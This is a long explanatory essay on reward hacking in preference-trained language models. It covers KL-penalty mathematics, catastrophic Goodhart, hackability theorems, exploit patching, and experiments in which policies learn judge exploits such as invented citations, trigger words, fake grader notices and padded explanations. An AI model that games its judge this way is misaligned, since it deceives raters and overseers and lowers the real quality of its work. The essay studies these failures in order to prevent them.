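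As with baseline acceptance, the result depends on which answers the exploit is compared with. Raters may prefer a good honest answer to an invented citation, but prefer the invented citation to the vague or wrong honest answer a policy tends to give when a question is too hard for it. An average win rate can also hide differences between versions of the same exploit. If raters reject clumsy inventions and prefer convincing ones, an exploit that wins 40 per cent of its comparisons overall may include a convincing version that wins 60 per cent. A reward model that can tell the two versions apart will score the convincing one highly.

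### A price on rarity

The KL penalty is the one common part of training that does charge for unlikely behaviour. With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the trained policy gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, treats β as a price on raising the probability of answers that π₀ considered unlikely.

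The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by differentiating with respect to the probability of each answer, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compare an exploit with the honest answers by taking the ratio of their probabilities. The exploit's odds are its starting odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward.

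Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million, β = 0.05, and the judge accepts the exploit 90 per cent of the time and honest answers 10 per cent of the time. The reward gap is 0.8, so training multiplies the exploit's starting odds by exp(0.8/0.05), or about 8.9 million, which makes them roughly 9 to 1 in its favour. A policy that uses the exploit in nine answers out of ten has a KL divergence of about 12, and the resulting penalty of 0.61 is less than the 0.72 it gains in average reward. The comparison resembles Becker's rule, with the KL penalty in place of the expected punishment.

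The odds of the exploit are proportional to its starting probability and grow exponentially with its reward advantage. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the odds would fall from 9:1 to about even, and an extra 0.12 of reward would restore them. For the one-in-a-million exploit to become as likely as the honest answers, the reward gap has to be 0.05 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.69. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward answers, where the rarer answer had the higher reward. They calculated that the switch from one to the other would occur at β = 0.132, and it occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

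Under a KL penalty, better raters can protect the policy even while the exploit still gets a higher reward than honest answers. If they accept the exploit 70 per cent of the time instead of 90, the reward gap drops to 0.6 and the odds fall to about 1 exploit to 6 honest answers. When the gap is zero, the ratio of exploits to honest answers stays the same as in the starting policy, so a rare exploit remains rare.

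This protection weakens as β falls. With the gap at 0.6, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.04 brings the odds back to more than 3 to 1 in favor of the exploit. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when β is small enough, any advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the starting model. Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF methods to train reasoning have turned the penalty off.

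Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference, so that it measures distance from a more recent version of the policy. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k such rounds, each trained to its optimum, lead to the same policy as one round with β divided by k. For the one-in-a-million exploit with a gap of 0.4 and β at 0.05, the odds of the exploit are about 1 to 335 after one round, but 9 to 1 in its favour after two. In the paper's experiments, resets did better than this calculation suggests, giving clearly higher true quality than a lower β did.

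All these odds describe the end point of the objective, but a real run may stop well before it. A policy that has never produced the exploit can't move towards it, no matter how favourable the odds are.

### When the penalty fails

In these examples the reward lies between 0 and 1, but a reward model fitted to comparisons can return a number of any size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty still helps when the reward model is sometimes wrong by a very large amount. They wrote the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and found that whether the penalty helps depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

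An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the chance is 1/t³, so that one in a billion of the starting policy's answers has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead picks answers with errors above a million, one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. By picking ever larger errors, a policy can make its reward as high and its KL penalty as low as one likes. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so their true value has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

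The trick doesn't work with a *light-tailed* error. If the chance of exceeding t falls as e^(−t), both of those policies have a divergence of about 10, and looking for still larger errors doesn't reduce it. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value increase without limit.

Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models to score tens of thousands of sequences of random or model-generated text, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found in 1 per cent of its answers would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. It is more doubtful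 that the reward models' errors are independent of quality. Earlier experiments found that quality declines when a policy optimises a reward model too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that a lack of independence is the cause.

The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. A training run of 76,800 samples would almost certainly never sample an answer with a one-in-a-billion error, so it could not make such answers more common. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence keep growing.

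A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by limiting the size of the reward, which a judge that only accepts or rejects does automatically. That doesn't prevent ordinary exploits, since the one that reached odds of 9 to 1 never earned a reward above 1. Another option is to measure distance from the starting policy with *chi-squared divergence* instead of KL divergence. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post from the work that led to the paper, reports a later proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that reward can exceed true value by only a limited amount if the two are correlated under the starting policy and the chi-squared divergence stays below a maximum. Chi-squared divergence adds up (π − π₀)²/π₀ over all answers, with no logarithm to reduce the effect of rarity. Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to 90 per cent gives a KL divergence of about 12 but a chi-squared divergence of about 810,000.

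### The limit set by the training budget

If exploits are rare enough, training ends before the policy learns them, so a defender doesn't need to make them impossible. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their untrained model and found only 19 that used any of the 14 kinds of exploit they were looking for. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every exploit would reward about eight in a whole run, whereas the exploits that took over in their experiment had first collected hundreds of rewards. In a control run, where they had not taught the model any exploits beforehand, only five of 76,800 answers used one, and the model never learned to exploit the judge.

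The figures come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and they count exploits that it produced more or less by accident. The discovery formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on what the policy can work out. Suppose an exploit requires six independent choices, such as which claim to invent and which source to attribute it to. A policy that chooses blindly and gets each one right one time in ten will produce the exploit in one sample in a million. A policy that can reason about what its judge is likely to check, and gets each choice right half the time, will produce it in one sample in 64. In a run of 76,800 samples, before training has reinforced anything, the first policy has a 7 per cent chance of producing the exploit at least once, while the second produces it about 1,200 times.

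Such a policy only has to predict well what the reader of an answer will find convincing, which is also part of writing a good answer. This ability could raise the acceptance rate, because the policy can tailor each attempt to the judge.

The judge may also improve. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the theorem, one participant suggested that a reward model as capable as the policy, and continually updated with new data, might make errors that are small compared with true value. Such a judge would protect the policy by accepting fewer exploits, so this protection could still work after the policy had learned where to look for them.

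## Whether a judge's exploits can be removed at all

To remove exploits completely, a developer has to ensure that no output the policy can reach is both bad and rewarded. How hard this is depends on the meaning of "reach". In the strict sense, a language model can reach every permitted string because it gives each one some probability, so the judge must be right about every possible bad string. In a looser sense, the policy can reach only outputs it has a realistic chance of producing during training, and the judge may be wrong about the rest. Arguments that removal is impossible mostly rely on the strict sense, while arguments that it may be possible mostly rely on the looser one.

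### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the word *proxy* for a reward that stands in for what the designers really want, the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′),

where J is the average reward that a policy earns. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a policy that earns more from the proxy is never worse by the true reward.

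The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding the robot for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always makes the same choice about each room.

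That second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 on average but scores only 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the worse robot gets the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all randomised policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy in the same order. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It still holds if the policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards use different weights, some small change in the policy's behaviour will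 usually raise one sum and lower the other. Useful exceptions exist only for more restricted sets of policies. Every finite set has one, provided its policies don't all behave alike, and so do some infinite sets that leave out most small variations.

The theorem applies to language models, which are randomised policies whose probabilities change by small amounts in training, but it does not rule out removing a judge's exploits, because being unhackable is a much stronger condition than having no exploits. Suppose answers are bad, good or excellent, worth 0, 1 and 2, and a judge rejects every bad answer and accepts all the others. This judge has no exploits. Yet a policy whose answers are half excellent and half bad is worth 1.0 on average and scores 0.5, while one whose answers are 60 per cent good and 40 per cent bad is worth 0.6 and scores 0.6. The worse policy scores higher, so the true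 value and the judge's score form a hackable pair, even though full training against this judge would leave no bad answers.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend limiting which policies are possible or how far training optimises the reward, and checking the resulting policy before deployment.

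*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. The judge in the example passes this test unless the starting policy's answers are worth more than 1 on average. A developer who only wants training not to make the model worse can therefore accept many judges that fail the stricter test.

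### Qualities that the judge does not score

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is not a bug that developers can correct. They adapt an economic model from 1991, by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. An answer has N qualities, such as clarity and accuracy, and the judge scores only K of them. The policy has a limited amount of effort, and each extra unit spent on one quality improves it by less than the last. It divides its effort as if to maximise

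Σ w̃ᵢ gᵢ(eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the effort on quality i and gᵢ(eᵢ) is the level of quality that results. The weight w̃ᵢ is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the judge scores the quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't. Here wᵢ is the value that the designers place on the quality and rᵢ is the judge's reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the judge's score drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' own aims.

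Wang and Huang prove that the policy puts too little effort into the unscored qualities, and that its answers are worse than the same total effort could have produced. Suppose each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, the designers value clarity and accuracy equally, and the judge scores only clarity, at the same weight. The best answer comes from splitting effort equally between the two. With λ at 0.5, the policy puts 80 per cent of its effort into clarity, and its answer is worth 5 per cent less than the best one. With λ at 0.9, 99 per cent goes to clarity and the loss is 23 per cent.

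The theorem therefore proves that there is some loss, but not that the judge rewards bad answers. An answer 5 per cent worse than it could have been is hardly an exploit. Wang and Huang also accept that the distortion shrinks when effort spent on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence.

Their second result concerns policies that use tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools adds another. If every pair does, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who runs ten checks per tool could cover every quality with 10 tools, but only about a fifth of them with 100. The share of qualities that the judge covers falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows with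 the square of the number of tools.

This assumes that each quality needs its own check, but a single test of the finished work might cover many of them. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. Their own model contradicts this, because the designers' objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all N qualities. A policy that received that number as its reward would divide its effort perfectly. The score has to respond to each quality by the right amount, and counting the qualities doesn't show whether it does.

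### Blocking exploits one at a time

Developers usually discover exploits one at a time and change the judge to reject each one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, shows how this can fail, using an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. Its programmers notice that it is planning to give people heroin, and add a 100-point penalty for it. As the system becomes more capable, it turns to cocaine. After they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it looks into paying people to do so. Each patch seems to work until the system finds the closest option that the patch doesn't cover.

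The entry lists three conditions for this to happen. The system must be searching for something that meets a criterion, the options must be too numerous and varied for anyone to check them all, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Preference training for helpfulness meets all three.

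Blocking one exploit can make another worthwhile, but honest answers may still be the better alternative for the policy. Suppose half of a policy's answers use an exploit that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are honest answers that it accepts 20 per cent of the time. Average acceptance is 55 per cent, so a second, still rare exploit with 40 per cent acceptance doesn't spread. If the developer blocks the first exploit completely, average acceptance drops to 10 per cent and the second exploit starts to grow, faster in relative terms than honest answers. But if the judge accepts honest answers 60 per cent of the time, they grow faster than the second exploit and will normally displace it. Patching is therefore more likely to work on tasks that the policy can do well.

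Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. For example, a judge of legal advice could accept only statements it can match to the official text. This would block many exploits nobody has thought of yet, but it would also reject good advice that the judge could not check. In the comments, a reader named Paul replies that a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a few penalties looks so obviously unworkable that reasonable people won't build one. A reward model fitted to human ratings is less crude, because it can learn that drugging people is wrong after raters reject the use of a few particular drugs. The main uncertainty is then how far such lessons extend.

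In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, Beren Millidge compares patches to a higher "activation energy" and doubts that they extend far enough. He expects that training the judge against the policy, so that both improve together, would help for a time. But he objects that the policy can get as many verdicts from the judge as the developer will pay to compute, while the judge, at least in borderline cases, can learn what people want only from people. More computing doesn't produce more of their opinions. The annotators mentioned earlier took 419 seconds to compare two long answers. In that time, a policy could collect about 1,700 verdicts at the quarter of a second per answer in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

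The imbalance between verdicts and labels is real, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Thousands of the judge's verdicts may teach the policy the same lesson, while one human label can teach the judge to reject a whole class of answers. Millidge accepts that a label may teach more than a verdict, and that judging an answer is often easier than producing it. He conjectures that the policy eventually beats the judge under very strong optimisation, but no proof or experiment supports this. He attributes the hacking incident at OpenAI that prompted his essay to a simpler failure: any model that knew the company's rules could have recognised the behaviour as wrong, but the reward process never used that knowledge.

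Some of Millidge's proposals only make exploits harder to find, such as drawing judges at random from a varied group or giving the judge an archive of past exploits that the policy can't read. Another removes a reason for exploits to spread, which is that only an exploit can earn a reward on an impossible task. It lets the policy avoid a bad score honestly by reporting that the task is impossible, with evidence that a separate judge can check. Millidge aims to make exploiting the judge much harder than doing the task properly, not to eliminate exploits.

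### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

How much patching can achieve also depends on how many exploits there are. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, took up the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability in a program that has six removes a sixth of the ways in, but fixing one of six thousand achieves almost nothing. Geer believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the United States government to buy every one on the market and publish it. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, thought they were plentiful. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) went further and concluded that any modern software in use always has more to find.

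AI has since made finding vulnerabilities much easier. LWN's *Firefox* reports that one 2026 release of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, concluded that "the defects are finite" and that it will become possible to find them all, according to Slashdot's *Mozilla Uses Anthropic's Mythos To Fix 271 Bugs In Firefox*. In a forecast, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group also treats the number as finite for practical purposes. It adds that developers who removed every vulnerability probably couldn't know they had, and that any later change to the code, including a fix, could introduce a new one.

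A judge's exploits are harder to count than a program's vulnerabilities, because there are few if all invented citations count as one exploit and an enormous number if each counts separately. A more useful measure is how many other bad outputs the judge learns to reject when the developer corrects it on one. By that measure, exploits are sparse if correcting the judge on an invented housing act also teaches it to reject invented medical studies, and dense if the correction covers only housing law.

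Geer (2015) suggested estimating the total number of flaws with a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if two teams find 40 and 50 kinds of exploit in a judge, the estimate is 100 kinds if 20 are the same and 1,000 if only two are. The estimate will be too low when both teams find the easy exploits and miss the rest. Geer also proposed tracking the rate at which fixes appear, because a steady rate over the years suggests that there are too many flaws for the fixes to reduce noticeably. A developer could track successive corrections to a judge in the same way.

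Fixing flaws can still be worthwhile when they are dense. A reader's comment on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) points out that this depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In Anderson's example, Brian failed because his tests had almost no chance of finding the bug Paddy had found. The developer of a language model has an advantage over Brian because they can read the policy's outputs and see which exploits it is using.

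### Correcting the exploits that the policy finds

Defenders of RLHF argue from this advantage that a reward model should become robust after enough rounds of training and new ratings. They reason that if the reward model has a flaw, training will lead the policy to exploit it, and the exploit will appear in the policy's answers. People rate a sample of those answers and mark the exploit down. The developer updates the reward model with the new ratings, the exploit stops earning reward, and training continues until the next one appears.

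To be "robust" here, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the policy currently gives, not about every string. Each round of ratings makes it safe to train a little further. The developer deploys the policy and not the reward model, so the reward model's errors on answers the policy never gives don't matter.

Corrections to the reward model may come too slowly to remove its exploits. If each correction covers only a few similar answers, people may have to label most exploits individually. Training models on deliberately misleading inputs has generally made them more robust but still vulnerable. The policy also keeps learning between corrections. In a run like InstructGPT's, with 512 answers per step, a policy would receive 25,600 scores between corrections if the developer updated the reward model every 50 steps. To avoid reinforcing an exploit in the meantime, the developer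 could train the policy for a while, collect ratings, correct the reward model, and then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the training. This takes extra computing, but the final policy has never been rewarded for the exploits that people caught.

A more serious limitation is that raters must recognise the exploit. Almost any rater will correct a reward model that gives a high score to a string of meaningless symbols. But if the policy cites a false housing act and the rater believes it, the new rating reinforces the reward model's mistake. Repeated correction can therefore remove the reward model's errors in imitating its raters, but not the raters' own errors. It may even make the raters' errors more common, because the policy can still exploit them.

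Wang and Huang conjecture that this problem gets worse as policies become more capable. They suggest that beyond some threshold, a policy would gain more by making its answers harder to assess than by improving them, and could weaken the evaluation faster than the developer strengthened it. They present this as an open problem and have only a partial argument for it.

### Proofs and computationally sound arguments

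In cryptography, a *proof* protects the checker even from a cheater with unlimited computing power, while an *argument*, or computationally sound proof, protects it only from cheaters with realistic amounts. Ways to fake an argument exist, but finding one would take impractically long.

In the simplest proofs, cheating is impossible. If a policy outputs the claim that 8,633 is not prime and gives 89 and 97 as its factors, a rater can check by multiplying them. Other proofs leave a small chance of cheating by luck. Suppose a policy claims that two balls differ in colour, but they look identical to a colour-blind rater. The rater hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the policy whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the policy can only guess. However capable it is, it will pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts, which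 gives it a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256,000 attempts. With 40 rounds, that chance falls to about one in four million. A lucky success doesn't make another more likely, because the rater tosses the coin afresh each time.

In an argument, the policy might write an answer too long for the rater to read. Before the rater chooses which passages to check, the policy sends him a 256-bit fingerprint of the text, computed with a standard formula called a hash function. The rater then picks passages at random and uses further fingerprints to confirm that they belong to the original text. There are more possible texts than fingerprints, so some different texts share one. A policy that had found two such texts could show whichever version suited the rater's choice of passages. With a well-designed hash function, finding two texts that share a fingerprint takes about 2^128 attempts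 by the best general method, which is as hard as guessing a 128-bit key.

This exploit remains by the strict standard, because a fraudulent answer that passes the check exists, but the developer has removed it by the looser standard, since no training run could find that answer. The guarantee depends on the unproven assumption that the hash function has no shortcut. If someone finds one, the same pair of texts can fool the rater repeatedly.

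### What a rater would need

To get a comparable guarantee, a rater would first need a claim so exact that any bad answer makes it false. "This program sorts any list of numbers" can be that exact, but "this advice is helpful" is too vague. Even a perfect check guarantees only that the claim is true. If the specification is wrong, the policy can still earn reward for a program that meets it, even though nobody wanted that program.

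Deceiving the rater must also become harder much faster than checking does, just as lengthening a cryptographic key adds far more work for an attacker than for a legitimate user. Failed attempts must not reveal how close they came to succeeding, but a reward model's scores often reveal this.

Developers also need a reason to believe that deceiving the rater is hard. Cryptographers connect the security of a scheme to a problem that many experts have tried and failed to solve, but nobody has made such a connection for persuading a person. If testers spend a month trying to fool a rater and fail, the developer learns only that those testers couldn't do it in that time. A more capable policy may succeed within an hour.

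AI alignment researchers have proposed a procedure called *security amplification* that might supply some of the missing growth in difficulty. It measures the security of a person or an AI system by how hard it is to find an input that makes them behave badly. Each round should multiply that difficulty. If each round doubled it, 20 rounds would make an attack about a million times harder. The aim is to make bad inputs so rare that nobody encounters one, though some may remain.

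The suggested method is to divide a question among many people so that nobody sees all of it. To evaluate a long argument, one person might consider a single sentence, while another decides whether a conclusion follows from two premises without reading the full text of either. A phrase or story that would mislead someone who read the whole argument may then never reach anyone intact, so an attacker would have to write a text that misleads even when different people judge its parts separately.

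The method requires people who are already fairly secure, at least when they answer very small questions. Ten people could test about two million queries in a year at one every 30 seconds each, so it would be feasible to check whether random simple questions ever cause serious mistakes. But a policy in training doesn't choose its outputs at random, so it would find such questions sooner. The method also can't use skills that people can't divide into steps, such as translating a sentence by ear for the language. Some bad arguments might remain convincing at every level of detail.

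Researchers first hoped that dividing up questions would be enough, but it later became clear that this can't work without additional techniques. It also doesn't protect raters from the policy they are helping to train. Raters would also need a way to find out what the policy is doing and why for that protection, which is a separate unsolved problem.

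## Training experiments that vary how often an exploit is tried and rewarded

In ordinary preference training, nobody knows for certain which of the rewarded answers were good, so an exploit can look like progress. Researchers avoid this problem by training small policies on tasks with a definite right answer, such as arithmetic. A faulty judge supplies the reward, while a separate check, not used in training, records whether each answer was right. Researchers can then change how often the judge accepts an exploit, or how often the policy tries it, to test whether both rates matter as the theory predicts.

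### Random errors

Some of these experiments suggest that a judge need not be very good. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. They obtained correct verdicts from unit tests, then, with a chosen probability, reversed the verdicts for a whole group of answers to the same problem, so that passing programs scored as failures and failing ones as passes.

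With correct verdicts, training raised the model's score on held-out problems from 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing the verdicts for up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by two. At 40 per cent the score dropped substantially. There were only 90 held-out problems, and the confidence interval for 20 per cent reversal includes a loss of almost three points.

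The policy tolerates reversed groups because reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If that happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.2, the average is 60 per cent of the correct advantage and has the same sign. Errors in single answers seem to do more damage, since they also distort the comparisons within a group. Reversing 10 per cent of individual answers lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, while reversing 10 per cent of groups left it at 0.883.

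Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time. A bad program that earned a reward at one step was no more likely than any other bad program to earn one at the next, so there was no exploit to reinforce. They say that their controlled experiments don't cover a judge's persistent blind spots. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the outcome depended heavily on the model. The policy's true score peaked at 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and fell to 0.65 while the judge's own scores kept rising. They ran each judge only once and did not establish how the policy earned the extra reward.

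In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty judges and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors can still do harm. In one study that trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, they lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Wrong acceptances also do more harm than wrong rejections. When Rad and colleagues held Youden's J at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 per cent if most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 per cent if most were wrong acceptances. With a perfect judge, it reached 20.8 per cent.

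### Errors that a policy can reproduce

An error is *systematic* if it depends on something in the answer, such as a word or a format. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares systematic and random errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the percentage of new sums that two models solved after 500 steps of training. Before training, the models solved 21 and 16 per cent.

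| Judge's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A judge that accepted half of all wrong answers did little harm, but one that consistently rewarded a trigger word ruined the policy. The two trigger words had different effects because policies wrote different things along with them. Policies that learned to write "Certainly" mostly still did the arithmetic, but they stopped improving once almost every answer earned a reward. Policies that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output.

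Egashira and colleagues also used the flawed judge to train a version of Qwen that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The flaw had no effect on this model because it never wrote "python" during the run, although doing so would have earned a reward every time. The model learned arithmetic about as well as it would have with a perfect judge.

The next experiment used three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate run for each. The untrained policy used "reason step by" in 12.8 per cent of its answers and "let me verify" in 5.9 per cent, and both phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers. Rewarding the more common phrase brought the policy's final accuracy down to 2 per cent. In the run that rewarded the rarer phrase, accuracy reached 89 per cent because the policy learned to solve the sums and stopped using the phrase.

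Lowering the acceptance rate also worked. When the judge accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80 per cent of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as fast as with a perfect judge. The break-even rule explains why 50 per cent was low enough. These policies can learn to solve about nine sums in ten, and once they do, an exploit that works half the time scores well below average.

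This is the clearest evidence that a judge can protect a policy without rejecting every exploit. But a judge that makes fewer errors doesn't always lead to better training results. In another experiment, the judge accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct value. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range by accepting wrong answers only above the correct value, or only below it. The stricter judge made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it produced worse results, probably because it rewarded the policy for erring in one direction.

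*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when judges assessed explanations, a task closer to what human raters do. A four-billion-parameter policy had to say which features of a request had led an access-control program to allow or block it. The researchers could compute the correct reasons exactly for all 124,416 possible requests. One of their faulty judges checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.87. A judge that made random mistakes in reading the citations weakened what the policy learned but did not lead to padding.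 The judge that allowed padding also did harm in all ten replication runs, although the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

### Predicting which exploit takes over

In these experiments the researchers chose the judge's flaw, but real judges have many flaws, and a developer would like to know which ones a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could predict this before training from exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

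The judges checked the policy's answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones. The 14 kinds of exploit contained no mathematics and included a lone bracket, random characters, the words "Thought process:", a claim that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer, and a fake system notice telling the grader to say yes.

The policy almost never produced such answers on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with exploits. They made three starting policies this way. For each one, some kinds of exploit made up 0.3 per cent of the examples each, some 1.2 per cent and some 4 per cent, and the shares rotated so that every kind had each share once. A judge's acceptance rate for a given exploit was the same in every run, so any difference between the runs came from how often the policy tried it.

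They measured each judge's acceptance rates on 471 problems and each policy's attempt rates from 4,000 samples for each set of problems. From these they calculated every exploit's exposure and recorded it before training. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step:

- 24 runs paired four judges with the three starting policies, on both hard problems, which the original policy solved 17 per cent of the time, and easy ones, which it solved 76 per cent of the time.
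- Nine runs used three further judges on the hard problems, to see whether the predictions held for judges that had played no part in the main comparison.
- Three runs used a policy that had seen no exploits.

An exploit counted as having taken off when judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

That happened in 12 runs. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the exploit with the highest acceptance rate came first in six and the one with the highest attempt rate in two. In five runs, the exploit that came first had neither the highest attempt rate nor the highest acceptance rate, only the highest product of the two. Acceptance rate alone was still nearly as good as exposure at distinguishing exploits that took off from those that didn't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 94 per cent of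 the time, compared with 97 per cent for exposure.

Exposure also predicted the timing. The winners had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took off. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the results is

step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03.

At an exposure of 4 the line gives step 67, at 2 step 138, and at 1 step 281, just before the end of the run. Halving a judge's acceptance of such an exploit therefore roughly doubles the number of steps the exploit needs. At an exposure of 0.5 the line gives step 575, which protects a policy trained for 300 steps but might not protect one trained for 1,000.

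In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off. That figure depends on the length of the run and on which other exploits are competing, so it is not a safe level for other training runs. In later experiments, exploits with a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 took off after a different exploit had already spread.

No exploit became common on the easy problems, even at an exposure of 9.4. The judges were as easy to fool there as on the hard problems, accepting 14.7 per cent of exploits on both sets. But honest answers earned rewards much more often on the easy problems. This raised the average reward that an exploit had to beat and reduced the weight of each success, as the formula for the group-normalised advantage predicts. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections.

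Seeding 14 exploits at once is artificial, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with only two exploits each, which made up between 3 and 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs whose order by exposure differed from their order by one of its two components. For example, one judge accepted 90 per cent of claims that a theorem proved the answer and 61 per cent of claims of authority, but the policy made claims of authority about four times as often, and these took off first. In all six runs, the exploit with the higher exposure took off first, within the range of times predicted from exposure.

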